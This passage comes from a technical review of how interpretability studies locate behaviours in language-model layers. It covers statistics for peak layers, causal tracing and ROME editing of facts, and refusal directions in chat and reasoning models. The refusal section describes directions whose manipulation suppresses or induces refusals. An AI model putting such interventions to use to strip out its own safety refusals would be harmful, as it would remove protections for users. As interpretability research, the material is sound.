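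A control task typically gives each word a random label and keeps that label wherever the word occurs, so a probe can succeed only by memorising words. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Ferreira, Rozanova and colleagues (2021), in *Does My Representation Capture X?*, built software that runs both tasks with probes of increasing complexity. They advise distrusting the accuracy if it keeps rising as probes become more complex but selectivity starts to fall. They also recommend comparing vectors of the same length, since shorter ones may reach their best accuracy with a simpler probe.

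A baseline should be selected from as many candidates as the result it is compared with. Robbani tested 1,024 attention heads but only 33 candidates from the residual stream, and the heads' vectors were also much shorter. To make the comparison fair, Robbani added 1,024 random projections of the residual stream, each as short as a head's output, and selected the best head and the best projection in the same way. The heads still scored higher for five of the six types of group.

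Braun found that combining the two checks by subtracting a baseline and then taking the maximum can fail badly. Braun used a probe to detect whether a model had seen a set of test questions during training, by separating those questions from similar ones. The statistic was the probe's largest lead in accuracy over a baseline classifier at any layer, and Braun tested it by shuffling labels. In simulations where the model had not seen the questions, the test gave false positives 3% of the time when the baseline used 96 features and 99% of the time when it used 1,200. The number of items was fixed, so the larger baseline was harder to train. Its accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.57, which widened the probe's lead. Shuffling can't correct for this, because it removes differences in wording along with any trace of exposure.

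Braun therefore replaced the maximum with a weighted sum of the layers' accuracies, whose weights add up to zero. The baseline cancels out, so the sum measures the shape of the accuracy curve rather than its height. Wording alone can also bend the curve, so Braun estimated this effect from questions the model hadn't seen and subtracted it. On real models, this estimate varied 1.30 to 1.56 times as much as the shuffled results did. Once Braun included the estimate's uncertainty, the study's only significant p-value rose from 0.0075 to 0.0745. A test that treats an estimated baseline as exact will overstate the evidence.

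### Find the layers that could still be the best

To build a confidence set for the peak layer, the researcher compares layers on the same test items. Items that both layers get right, or both get wrong, don't help to decide between them. Only the discordant items count, those that one layer gets right and the other wrong. If b items favour one layer and c favour the other, then

z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

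This is McNemar's test. In an invented scan of 32 layers with 500 test items, layer 14 has the highest accuracy, 0.91. The table compares three other layers with layer 14.

| Layer | Accuracy | Only layer 14 right | Only this layer right | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.90 | 22 | 17 | 0.80 |
| 18 | 0.89 | 30 | 20 | 1.41 |
| 6 | 0.82 | 60 | 15 | 5.20 |

The usual threshold of 1.96 is too low, because the researcher didn't name layer 14 in advance. There are 32 × 31 / 2 = 496 pairs of layers, and a Bonferroni correction for all of them raises the threshold to about 3.9. Only the difference between layers 14 and 6 exceeds it, so layers 12, 14 and 18 stay in the confidence set. The other 28 layers need the same test. The researcher can accurately report that layer 14 had the highest score and that the data don't rule out layers 12 and 18. The researcher shouldn't report that these layers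 are equally good, since 500 items may be too few to reveal a real difference.

Correcting for all 496 pairs is stricter than necessary if the aim is only to give each truly best layer a 95% chance of being in the set. For that, the researcher tests, for each layer, whether any of the other 31 outperforms it, which lowers the threshold to about 2.95. The stricter threshold gives a 95% chance that the set contains *all* the best layers. The two guarantees differ only if several layers tie for best.

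Kim and Ramdas (2025), in *Locally minimax optimal and dimension-agnostic discrete argmin inference*, avoid the correction by splitting the test items. To decide whether layer 12 belongs in the set, the researcher uses one half to find its strongest rival and the other half to test whether that rival is better. This is a single one-sided test, so the threshold is only 1.64. Halving the data divides z by about 1.4, so the rival's lead would typically need z = 2.33 on all the items to exclude layer 12, compared with 2.95 under Bonferroni. Given enough data, the method is valid for any number of candidates, even if they tie or their scores are strongly correlated, as those of neighbouring layers are.

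Researchers often use a bootstrap instead. They draw 500 items at random from the 500 test items, allowing repeats, and note which layer scores highest. After thousands of draws, they report the range of winning layers. This works when one layer is clearly best but misleads when layers tie, because every draw reflects the chance differences in the original sample. If layers 12 and 14 were truly equal, the counts in the table would still make layer 14 beat layer 12 in about 79% of the draws, and a different set of 500 items could just as easily have made that share 5%. When many layers tie, one that happened to score a little low will almost never win, so the reported range can leave out a layer that is as good as any other. *Does a Developed Comorbidity Index Really Add Value?* (2026), a paper on choosing between medical indices, recommends drawing samples smaller than the original when candidates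 tie exactly.

In *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) published bootstrap intervals for peak layers that may be much too narrow. They trained probes to detect errors in the citations that Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a 64-layer model, writes from memory. The 95% interval contains only layer 2 for errors in the year, and runs from layer 44 to 46 for errors in the authors' names. The paper describes 10,000 resamples with random noise (standard deviation 0.001) added to break ties, but doesn't mention resampling the citations or their topics.

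Sampling error is probably far larger than 0.001. Judging by the published counts, the test set has roughly 1,000 correct and 1,000 wrong years, which would give an AUROC of 0.83 a standard error of about 0.009 even if all the citations were independent. Layers share part of that error, so the error in the difference between two layers is smaller. But the test citations cover only ten topics, and citations on the same topic probably resemble each other, which would make the error larger. For errors in the venue, the interval runs from layer 4 to layer 48, as it should for a nearly flat curve.

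### Keep related items together

Sentences from one template tend to succeed or fail together, and treating them as independent can make a location look far more certain than it is. Suppose the 500 items in the invented scan come from 25 templates with 20 sentences each. If layer 14 handles one template better than layer 6 does, it may gain on most of those 20 sentences at once. The number of independent items that the test set is worth is about

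500 / (1 + 19r)

where r is the correlation, within a template, of the differences between the two layers. If r is 0.2, the 500 items are worth only 104. The z for layer 6 then falls from 5.20 to 2.37, so even a layer that trails by nine points stays in the confidence set.

The remedy is to treat the template as the unit, resampling all its sentences or flipping their signs together. Robbani's patching experiment had 240 items for each type of group, made from 12 pairs of personas with 20 questions each. Robbani flipped signs by pair rather than by question, which leaves 2¹² = 4,096 possible patterns, few enough to check them all. Related items must also stay on the same side of any split between training and test data. Rubin and colleagues made nine versions of each passage, each with a different sentence altered, and kept all nine in the same fold.

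Even a carefully grouped comparison of test items treats the trained probes as fixed, although a different training sample would have produced slightly different probes. In Braun's simulations, a bootstrap that kept the probe fixed had a false positive rate of up to 9% when the nominal rate was 5%, while shuffling and retraining had a rate of about 2%. To support a claim about layers rather than about one set of probes, researchers should retrain the probes on several training samples and check whether the confidence set changes.

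### How many items a peak needs

The number of items needed to separate two layers depends on the gap between them and on how often they disagree:

n ≈ (z₁ + z₂)² × D / δ²

Here δ is the gap in accuracy, D is the share of discordant items, z₁ is the significance threshold and z₂ sets the power, the chance of detecting a real gap. For 80% power, z₂ is 0.84. If the gap is one percentage point and 6% of items are discordant, an uncorrected test at the 0.05 level needs

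(1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.06 / 0.01² ≈ 4,700 items

This figure applies only if the researcher chose the two layers beforehand. Correcting for comparisons between one layer and the 31 others raises it to about 8,600, and correcting for all 496 pairs of layers raises it to about 13,400. With 500 items, even the uncorrected test can reliably detect only gaps of about three points or more.

Testing the layers on the same items takes much less data because neighbouring layers make many of the same errors, which leaves fewer discordant items, where one layer is right and the other wrong. If two layers were each right 90% of the time and made their errors independently, 18% of items would be discordant, and the uncorrected test would need about 14,000 items.

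A claim about a range of layers is easier to test than a claim about a single layer. *Signatures of semantic search in the activations of large language models* groups each model's layers into five depth ranges for one of its analyses. Five ranges form only ten pairs to compare, and results often differ more between distant parts of a network than between neighbouring layers. A range may be precise enough for choosing where to monitor or steer a model.

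Adding items until the peak becomes significant isn't a valid way to reach the required number, because every extra look at the results is another chance for a false positive. Asiaee recommends confidence sequences, which are intervals that remain valid however often the researcher checks them. They can also save computation in a patching scan, which needs separate model runs for each layer, because the researcher can stop testing clearly worse layers and use the remaining runs on the contenders. Asiaee's experiments compare circuits and compressed networks rather than layers, so the savings in a layer scan are still unmeasured. Asiaee also asks researchers to label any uncorrected intervals they report after a scan as uncorrected.

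## Factual recall and the early-to-middle MLP layers

The best-known claim about where a language model stores something concerns facts and comes from a 2022 study of GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer OpenAI model. The study concluded that early and middle MLP layers recall facts about a subject while the model processes the last token of the subject's name. The claim described a region of the network, based on an average over many facts. But editing a fact requires choosing particular layers, so people came to use the peak of that average to choose layers for individual facts.

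### Causal tracing step by step

Causal tracing is a denoising form of activation patching, with random noise in place of a second prompt. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used it on prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should complete with "Seattle". Each trace takes three kinds of run:

1. **Clean run.** The model reads the intact prompt, and the researcher saves its activations at every token and layer.
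2. **Corrupted run.** The researcher adds noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens ("Space Needle") before they enter the first layer. The noise has three times the standard deviation of ordinary token vectors, so the model largely loses track of the subject and the probability of "Seattle" falls.
3. **Restored run.** The researcher repeats the corrupted run but overwrites one activation, at one token and one layer, with its value from the clean run. Everything after that point runs as usual.

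The indirect effect of an activation is the probability that restoring it brings back:

indirect effect = P(answer in restored run) − P(answer in corrupted run)

The total effect is the whole drop that the noise caused, P(answer in clean run) − P(answer in corrupted run).

Meng and colleagues averaged these effects over 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL already completed correctly, with ten samples of noise for each. The right answer had an average probability of 27.0% in the clean run and 8.5% in the corrupted run, a total effect of about 18.5 percentage points. The best restoration of MLP outputs at the last subject token raised the probability to 15.0%, an indirect effect of 6.5 points, or about 35% of the total.

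A "layer" in these results can mean two things. For the residual stream, "layer 15" covers everything written up to that point. For MLP or attention outputs, a layer number refers to a window of ten layers, from four below the named layer to five above it, so a score for "layer 17" in the MLP scan covers layers 13 to 22. The researchers restored all ten outputs together because restoring just one, though more specific, generally had negligible effects. Layer numbers can also differ by one between papers, because most of the studies discussed here count from 0, whereas Hase and colleagues count from 1.

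### The claim and the editing method built on it

The traces of GPT-2 XL had two peaks. One was in the last layers at the final token of the prompt, which is unsurprising because the model is about to produce its answer there. The other was in the middle layers at the last token of the subject. Restoring the residual stream at that token had its largest indirect effect, 8.7 points, at layer 15. Restoring only the MLP outputs had its largest effect in the ten layers centred on layer 17, while restoring only the attention outputs at the same token recovered just 1.6 points.

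Meng and colleagues also tested whether the MLPs were needed or only happened to carry the information. They restored the residual stream at one layer while holding the MLP outputs at that token at their corrupted values, which is called severing the MLPs. Restoring the lowest layers then lost its effect, so that effect must have depended on MLPs in later layers. Restoring higher layers kept most of its effect, as expected if the MLPs had already made their contribution by then. Severing attention instead did not produce this pattern.

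From these results, the researchers proposed that each middle MLP layer takes in a representation of the subject and adds some remembered properties to the residual stream, and that attention in later layers copies the accumulated result to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that a fact could be stored equally well in any of the middle MLP layers. If so, layers 15 and 17 had no special role. Their confidence intervals separate the peak region from the rest of the network, but they don't report a test of layer 15 against layer 14 or 16. When they traced four other models with 334 million to 20 billion parameters, they again found strong MLP effects at the last subject token, but the peaks were at different layers. In the two largest, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, early attention also mattered more than in GPT-2 XL.

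The study's second line of evidence was an editing method called Rank-One Model Editing, or ROME. It changes one weight matrix, W, in a single MLP layer. The researchers treat this matrix as a memory that turns a key vector k, standing for the subject, into a value vector Wk, carrying what the model knows about it. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME first computes a key k\* by averaging the MLP's internal activation at the last subject token over a set of short random contexts. It then searches for a value v\* that makes the model answer "Paris", and replaces W with

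Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

The matrix C summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text, and including it minimises the disturbance to other memories. Multiplying Ŵ by k\* gives exactly v\*, so the layer now returns the new value for this subject.

Meng and colleagues then tried ROME at many layers and tokens of GPT-2 XL. Edits worked best at the last subject token, and edits at layer 18 carried over best to rephrased prompts. Tracing effects had peaked at layers 15 and 17, so the two methods seemed to confirm each other.

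### Corruption, metric and window

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, tested three choices in the tracing procedure on GPT-2 XL with 145 pairs of factual prompts. All three affected how sharp the peak was, and one also affected which token it fell on.

They first replaced the noise with another real subject, turning "The Eiffel Tower is in" into "The Colosseum is in". When they restored five MLP layers together, they saw a clear peak around layer 16 with noise but a barely noticeable one with the alternative subject. Across all the window sizes they tried, the noise peak was two to five times as high. The original study had checked its results against different kinds of noise and against corrupting one more token, but never against a different subject.

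Noise may disrupt the model in ways beyond hiding the subject, because its training did not include such inputs. Zhang and Nanda looked for signs of this in GPT-2 small, on the Mary-and-John task described earlier. On intact prompts, the attention heads that copy the answer put 0.58 of their attention on the correct name. When the researchers swapped the names in the prompt, the heads still worked normally, with the roles of the names reversed. When they added noise instead, the heads split their attention between the two names, 0.26 to 0.21. Restoring the heads that normally guide them recovered all of the lost performance after a swap, but only about half after noise.

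The researchers call this evidence tentative, and it comes from a different task and a smaller model. Noise also doesn't always produce the sharper peak. For addition and subtraction in GPT-J, replacing the numbers produced a peak up to four times as concentrated as adding noise. Zhang and Nanda therefore don't call the factual peak an illusion, but they recommend replacement wherever a suitable alternative exists.

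The choice of metric most affects which token appears important. The original study measured the probability of the right answer. A common alternative is the logit difference, which is the logit of the right answer minus that of a wrong one. Zhang and Nanda summed the MLP effects over all layers, then divided the total at the last subject token by the total at the subject's middle tokens.

| Corruption | Ratio measured by probability | Ratio measured by logit difference |
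|---|---|---|
| Different subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

With noise and the logit difference as the metric, the middle tokens had the larger total effect. Using probability instead probably favours the last subject token. When an answer is unlikely, its probability grows roughly exponentially with its logit, so one large gain in the logit raises the probability more than several small gains of the same total size. The last subject token remains important under both metrics, but how much more important it is than its neighbours depends heavily on the metric.

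The third choice is how many layers to restore together. When Zhang and Nanda restored one MLP layer at a time, the peak at layer 15 was weak, and under some settings they saw none. Restoring a window of several layers at once had more effect than the sum of the separate restorations, by a factor of 1.40 for three layers, 1.75 for five and 1.59 for ten. The layers in a window may do something together that none of them can do alone, or the wider restoration may keep corrupted information from getting back in. In either case, the score measures the effect of restoring the whole window, not just the layer at its centre.

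Wide windows also make the location less precise. Suppose the MLP in layer 12 produced the entire effect. Every ten-layer window that includes it would score the same, so the scan would show a plateau from layer 7 to layer 16. A peak within such a plateau could only come from noise in the data or from small contributions by other layers. For GPT-2 XL, the ten-layer scan is therefore good evidence for a broad region but can't distinguish layer 17 from layer 14.

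Researchers also have to decide which high scores to ignore. The scans of GPT-2 XL show large effects in the first three layers, which Zhang and Nanda leave out of their discussion because the first MLP strongly affects this model's output on any task. The exclusion is reasonable, but it relies on knowledge from outside the scans.

### One fact, several layers

A stable average can hide large differences between prompts. Benz and colleagues traced three wordings of the same fact in GPT-2 XL:

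| Prompt | Layer |
|---|---|
| "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of" | 12 |
| "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of" | 16 |
| "The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in" | 20 |

For the Space Needle, the wording in the earlier example traced to layer 18, and two other wordings traced to layer 14. The researchers used these few prompts to demonstrate a piece of software, and they say the variation needs a proper study. They also report that the results tended to fall in a similar region of the model. The examples undermine the practice of tracing one prompt and editing the layer that ranks highest, but they don't contradict the 2022 claim, which concerned an average over 1,000 facts.

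The original study also contains signs of this variation. When Meng and colleagues chose the best token and run of consecutive MLP layers separately for each fact, the probability of the right answer rose to 23.6% on average, compared with 15.0% at the best single location for all facts. Some of this gap arises because choosing the highest result for each fact inflates the average by chance, but some facts clearly depended on a different token from the one in the shared location. For the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric, the decisive token was "Mitsubishi", and "Electric" hardly mattered.

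GPT-J shows a similar spread over layers. Hase and colleagues traced 652 facts and found that many had their largest effect outside layers 4 to 9, where editing methods usually intervene. Some peaked at layers 1 to 3 and others at layers 16 to 20.

Whether a prompt is written or spoken can matter even more than its wording. *Do Factual Recall Mechanisms Carry over from Text to Speech* (Modica, Landin and colleagues, 2026) tested SpiritLM, a version of the text model Llama 2 trained further on a mixture of speech and text. It used written and spoken factual prompts, keeping only those the model could complete. For written prompts, the trace was nearly identical to that of Llama 2, with strong MLP effects at the subject. For spoken prompts, these effects were still detectable but much weaker and more spread out.

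This doesn't show that speech uses a different store of facts. Speech splits a name into many more tokens, and the researchers had to estimate which of them belonged to the subject. The prompts were also synthetic recordings, and an automatic transcriber got 19% of the words wrong, though proper names are hard to transcribe anyway. Whatever the cause, the location found with written prompts is a poor guide to what a trace will look like when the same model is given speech.

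### Whether successful editing confirms a location

If a fact is stored in a particular layer, editing that layer should work better than editing another one. Hase and colleagues tested this on 652 facts in GPT-J. For each fact, they traced the MLP layers in windows of five, then used ROME to insert a false answer at nine layers, one at a time. They scored each edit by how much it raised the false answer's probability, as a fraction of the largest possible increase.

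At layer 6, the layer ROME usually edits in this model, facts with stronger traces were slightly *harder* to edit (correlation −0.13). At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. In a regression predicting edit success, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

Part of the reason is that ROME works at almost every layer. Its average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last. Most of the variance that the layer explains must therefore come from the difference between the last layer and the rest, which left little else for tracing to predict. But the result doesn't depend on these high scores. Hase and colleagues repeated the analysis with four editing methods and five kinds of edit, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. In these tests the layer explained 58.5%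 of the variance on average, and tracing explained at most 3.2 percentage points of the remainder.

That maximum came from a task they designed to resemble tracing as closely as possible, in which they trained the model to answer correctly despite noise on the subject. Even on that task, always editing the same early-to-middle layer would have worked better than using the traces to choose a layer.

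Hase and colleagues think tracing and editing answer different questions, so they don't conclude that tracing is wrong. Tracing shows where the model carries information about a fact while it processes a prompt, and editing shows where an intervention can change the answer. A strong enough addition to the residual stream at one layer can override what five or ten other layers have written. They summarise this as "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." This is close to the original conjecture that any middle layer would work.

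One edit illustrates the difference between overriding a stored fact and rewriting it. Benz and colleagues converted the residual stream of GPT-2 XL into logits after every layer as the model completed "Elon Musk was born in". "South", the start of the right answer, became the leading token at layer 42. After a ROME edit at layer 17 changed the birthplace to Germany, "Germany" was already the leading token at layer 24. If the edit had simply replaced the stored fact, the new answer should have emerged at about the same depth as the old one.

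A successful edit at the traced layer is weak evidence that the fact was stored there, because ROME edits at other layers of GPT-J mostly succeed too. Likewise, success at an untraced layer doesn't show that the trace was mistaken.

The regressions include the choice of layer as a separate variable, so they test whether tracing an individual fact adds anything to knowing which layers are good to edit in general. They don't test whether the average trace has the same shape as the average editing curve, as the 2022 study did. Park and Jo (2026) made that comparison for two diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream, in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*. They traced facts in windows of layers, edited other facts in windows of four layers, and computed the rank correlation between the two curves.

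The correlation between tracing effect and editing success was 0.98 for LLaDA and 0.33 for Dream. In Dream, the tracing effect declined after the early and middle layers, while editing continued to work well over a much wider range of layers. Tracing itself doesn't seem to have caused the mismatch, because two other methods, one based on gradients and one that set MLP outputs to zero, each had a correlation of 0.98 with tracing in Dream.

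The correlation of 0.98 is less precise than it looks. Neighbouring windows share most of their layers, so both curves are smooth and have far fewer independent points than windows. Two smooth curves that are high in the first half of a network and low in the second will have a high rank correlation even if they peak at different layers. The LLaDA result supports editing in the traced region, but the Dream result shows that this can't be assumed for a new model. Park and Jo therefore chose which layers to edit by trying them out.

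### The conflict over Qwen

Tests on newer model families have mostly found the early MLP site again, but the results for Alibaba's Qwen models are disputed. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) traced 17 models, each on a sample of 100 facts it completed correctly. They included GPT, Llama and Qwen models, as well as smaller DeepSeek models that DeepSeek had built by further training existing Qwen and Llama models.

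When Choe and colleagues restored activations at the last subject token, early MLP layers had the largest effects in most GPT and Llama models. In the Qwen-based models, early attention layers also had large effects, and the researchers concluded that these models store facts mainly in attention. The pattern didn't follow model family exactly; GPT-2 Large, for instance, also showed a strong contribution from early attention.

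They got a different result with a second method, in which they severed attention or MLP outputs in the layers where the effects were most concentrated and measured how much of the indirect effect disappeared.

| Model | Lost by severing attention | Lost by severing MLPs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31% | 70% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 11% | 89% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 8% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0% | 84% |

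By this measure, the Qwen-based models depend on MLPs about as much as Llama does, and hardly at all on attention. Choe and colleagues argue that severing underestimates attention, because information can take another route when one attention layer is blocked. They therefore tried a third method, setting the outputs of five consecutive layers to zero at the last subject token. They counted how many of the model's 50 most likely next tokens were related to the subject, according to text retrieved from Wikipedia. Zeroing early attention greatly reduced this number in most of the Qwen-based models.

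This third result can't easily settle the disagreement. Zeroing five layers of attention may stop the model from identifying the subject, which would make every later step fail regardless of where the facts are stored. The count also measures whether the model represents the subject rather than whether it can complete the particular fact. Here too, the exceptions don't divide by model family. Llama-3.2-3B had a clear drop when early attention was zeroed, while the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model based on Qwen gave inconsistent results.

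Park and Jo traced Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as one of the ordinary models they compared with their diffusion models. They found that the main early site was in the MLPs, as in Llama, and that early attention played a secondary role. They traced at least 676 facts in Qwen, far more than the 100 in the other study, but they used only one Qwen model, and it had been post-trained.

The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. In an appendix, Choe and colleagues describe both MLPs and attention as contributing in the early layers of the Qwen family, so the dispute is mainly about which contributes more. The answer may depend on the window size, or how many layers are restored at a time. Park and Jo restored ten, but Choe and colleagues don't state their number. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the attention effect was concentrated in the fourth layer. A narrow window would capture almost all of such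 an effect but only a small part of an MLP contribution spread over many layers. A wide window would add the MLP contributions together.

The restoration and severing results could also both be right. Early attention may help establish who or what the subject is, and the MLPs may then supply facts about it. The corrupted run lacks the subject's identity, so restoring early attention outputs brings it back and lets the later MLPs supply those facts. In the severing test, the restored residual stream may already contain the identity, in which case cutting off attention would have little effect, while cutting off the MLPs would still remove the facts.

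One experiment suggests that this explanation is incomplete. If early attention only combined the words of a long name, it should have no effect for subjects with a single token. Choe and colleagues tested 100 such subjects, and the Qwen-based models still relied on early attention more than the GPT models did. Early attention might still pass on the identity of a single token, but nobody has tested that directly. Choe and colleagues also compared the models' MLP sizes, numbers of attention heads, attention designs, tokenizers and vocabulary sizes, and none of these alone explained the difference.

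On balance, the evidence suggests that early-to-middle MLP layers are a site of factual recall in Qwen too, and that early attention contributes more than it does in most GPT and Llama models. The severing results do not show that Qwen stores its facts in attention.

### Diffusion and mixture-of-experts models

Diffusion models are a demanding test of the original claim because they are trained to fill in masked tokens using the text on both sides, whereas GPT-2 and Llama predict each token from the ones before it. Park and Jo still found the same early site in LLaDA and Dream, mainly in the MLPs at the last subject token. Dream also shared Qwen's secondary attention effect, which is unsurprising because its developers started from Qwen2.5's weights.

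The effects were weaker in the diffusion models. Lower confidence could have explained this, because traces tend to be sharper when a model gives its answer a higher probability. Park and Jo therefore compared facts to which both models in a pair gave about the same probability. LLaDA's peak was still only 18% to 57% as high as Llama's, and Dream's was 41% to 72% as high as Qwen's. Park and Jo infer that diffusion models spread recall over more layers and tokens. In three further pairs of models, the early site again fell within the subject, although in one small diffusion model the peak was at the subject's first token instead of its last.

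Mixture-of-experts models replace the MLP in a layer with a set of smaller networks, called experts, and send each token to only a few of them. Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, traced facts in two such models. The best layer was 44 of 48 in Qwen3-30B-A3B and 19 of 32 in Mixtral-8x7B. These layers can't be compared with the much earlier site found in other models, because the researchers restored outputs at the final token of the prompt, where the model prepares its answer, instead of at the last subject token. The early MLP claim therefore remains untested in these two models.

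The study by Lu and colleagues is more useful as an example of how to report a peak. They chose the best layer in each model using 128 facts, then tested it on another 128. In Qwen3, layer 44 was best on both sets. In Mixtral, they first chose layer 19, but layer 21 scored slightly higher on the new facts (0.496 against 0.457, in units of logit difference), so they describe layer 19 as part of a broader band.

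In the chosen layer of Qwen3, a single expert accounted for about half of the layer's effect and did more than the other experts active on the same prompts. In Mixtral, the selected expert did less than the other active one. Restoring both active experts together worked better than restoring other pairs from the same layer, so the effect came from the pair rather than the selected expert alone.

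## Refusal and the rule used to choose its layer

Developers train chat models to decline harmful requests, and many papers name a layer where a model represents this refusal. The layer they usually name comes from a search with several filters, one of which excludes the last fifth of the network in advance, whereas the site for factual recall came from the peak of an averaged curve.

### The refusal direction and its filters

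A refusal direction is the difference between two averages. The researcher runs a model on harmful and harmless requests and records the residual stream at one layer l and one token position i:

r(l, i) = mean of h(l, i) over harmful requests − mean of h(l, i) over harmless requests

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found that a single direction largely governed refusal in each of 13 open chat models. According to a summary in *Minionese* (2026), Wollschläger and colleagues later found families of directions that can each govern refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed a direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal and found that the directions differed. Those for refusals on safety grounds were closer to one another than to those for refusals for lack of ability. The direction, and perhaps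 its best layer, can therefore depend on which refusals are in the sample.

The formula gives a different vector for every layer and position. Arditi and colleagues considered only the formatting tokens between the user's request and the model's answer. Llama-3 8B has five of these and 32 layers, which makes 160 candidates. The researchers measured each candidate's influence on refusal with 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests, and chose the most influential one that passed three filters:

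- The direction had to be able to produce refusals of harmless requests.
- Intervening on it had to leave the model's output on harmless requests nearly unchanged (a divergence below 0.1).
- Its layer had to be in the first 80% of the network.

The third filter excludes the last fifth of the network's layers because a direction there may just represent "I" or "As", the words these models tend to begin a refusal with. A search with this filter therefore cannot show that refusal is best represented in those layers.

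| Family and model sizes | Chosen layer / number of layers | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.8B, 7B, 14B, 72B | 15/24, 17/32, 23/40, 62/80 | 0.63, 0.53, 0.58, 0.78 |
| Yi 6B, 34B | 20/32, 37/60 | 0.63, 0.62 |
| Gemma 2B, 7B | 10/18, 14/28 | 0.56, 0.50 |
| Llama-2 7B, 13B, 70B | 14/32, 26/40, 21/80 | 0.44, 0.65, 0.26 |
| Llama-3 8B, 70B | 12/32, 25/80 | 0.38, 0.31 |

The median depth is 0.56, but the range is wide. In the three models with 80 layers, the chosen layers were 21, 25 and 62. The filters also seem to have affected some of the choices. The search in Qwen 72B stopped at layer 63, just after the chosen layer 62, and a later layer might have been chosen if the search had continued. The direction for Llama-3 70B barely passed the first filter, scoring 0.13 against a minimum of 0, while Llama-3 8B scored 7.7. For Gemma 7B and Llama-2 13B, the divergence was just above 0.09, close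 to the limit. Slightly stricter thresholds would have excluded the chosen direction in all three models, and its replacement could have come from another layer.

Arditi and colleagues tested the chosen directions on separate requests, so the winner's curse doesn't affect their evidence that these directions govern refusal. They didn't test the layer numbers in the same way. And in one of their two main tests, they intervened at every layer at once. For that test, the chosen layer is only where they measured the direction, which is weak evidence of where the model uses it.

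### Changing the rule

The 2024 search depends on knowing which words a model uses to begin a refusal. In *COSMIC*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) replaced the score based on those words with one based on the model's activations, but still excluded late layers. They then made selection harder by adding an instruction that caused each of six models to refuse every validation request, harmful or not. With one of the two kinds of intervention they tried, the search chose the same layer as before in each model.

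This shows that the method is stable, but it is weaker evidence about the location, because both times the candidate directions came from the same unaltered training requests and the same layers were excluded. Siu and colleagues give another reason why layer numbers can differ by one between papers. The same direction is at layer 14 if researchers number it by the layer that outputs it, and at layer 15 if they number it by the layer that receives it as input.

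Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, used a simpler rule on Llama-3.1-8B. They looked for the layer where refused harmful requests and answered harmless ones were furthest apart along the refusal direction. The gap peaked at layers 11 and 17, and they used layer 11. Unlike Cohen's d, their measure doesn't divide the distance between averages by the spread, so a different measure of separation might favour layer 17.

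The choice of rule can change both the layer selected and the conclusion drawn about the model. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, copied activations between harmful and harmless requests with matched wording and measured the change in the model's refusal signal. At layer 16 of Llama-3.1-8B, activations from the harmful request raised the signal, but activations from the harmless one did not detectably lower it. A summary measure of this asymmetry was +0.82 at layer 16 and −0.28 at layer 12, where the confidence interval included zero.

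Reblitz-Richardson concludes that refusal in Llama is already settled by layer 16, so a measurement there comes too late. A researcher who had scanned only that layer could have mistaken the asymmetry for a general property of the model. Reblitz-Richardson chose layer 12 from the usable layers, 8 to 14, and calls this choice a "researcher degree of freedom".

### Reasoning models

An ordinary chat model begins its answer right after the prompt, so researchers look for refusal in the prompt's last tokens. A reasoning model first writes a chain of thought, and can settle on refusal at any point in it. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, sampled several chains of thought for each prompt and several answers for each chain. Answers to the same prompt varied less when they also shared a chain. The standard deviation of a compliance score between 0 and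 1 fell from 0.212 to 0.108 in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, and from 0.045 to 0.003 in GPT-OSS-20B. At least some of the decision must therefore happen after the prompt ends.

On prompts where the chain of thought mattered most, the Llama-based model often settled the outcome in its first sentence, whereas GPT-OSS did so more gradually.

Yamaguchi and colleagues computed one refusal direction at the end of the prompt and another by averaging over all tokens of the written reasoning. The table gives the layers they chose, with relative depth in brackets.

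| Model | Number of layers | End of prompt | Written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 32 | 15 (0.47) | 23 (0.72) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 28 | 17 (0.61) | 21 (0.75) |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | 17 (0.47) | 23 (0.64) |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 24 | 15 (0.63) | 19 (0.79) |

In all four models, the layer chosen for the written reasoning is four to eight layers later than the one chosen for the end of the prompt. If each order were equally likely, all four would be later by chance one time in sixteen, and two of the models learned from the same teacher, so the pattern is only suggestive. Its cause is also unclear, because the researchers changed both the tokens and the examples they compared. At the end of the prompt, they compared prompts the model consistently refused with prompts it consistently answered, while for the written reasoning they compared individual chains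 of thought that led to refusals with ones that led to answers.

The layers chosen at the end of the prompt are all between 15 and 17, but the models differ in depth, so the layers' relative depths range from 0.47 to 0.63. Yamaguchi and colleagues chose each layer by testing directions on a small part of their test set and picking the one that had the largest effect on refusal while leaving the answers coherent. All eight chosen layers are odd-numbered, which suggests that the researchers tried only every second layer. If so, an even-numbered layer could have been better in any of these models.

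### Harmfulness and refusal

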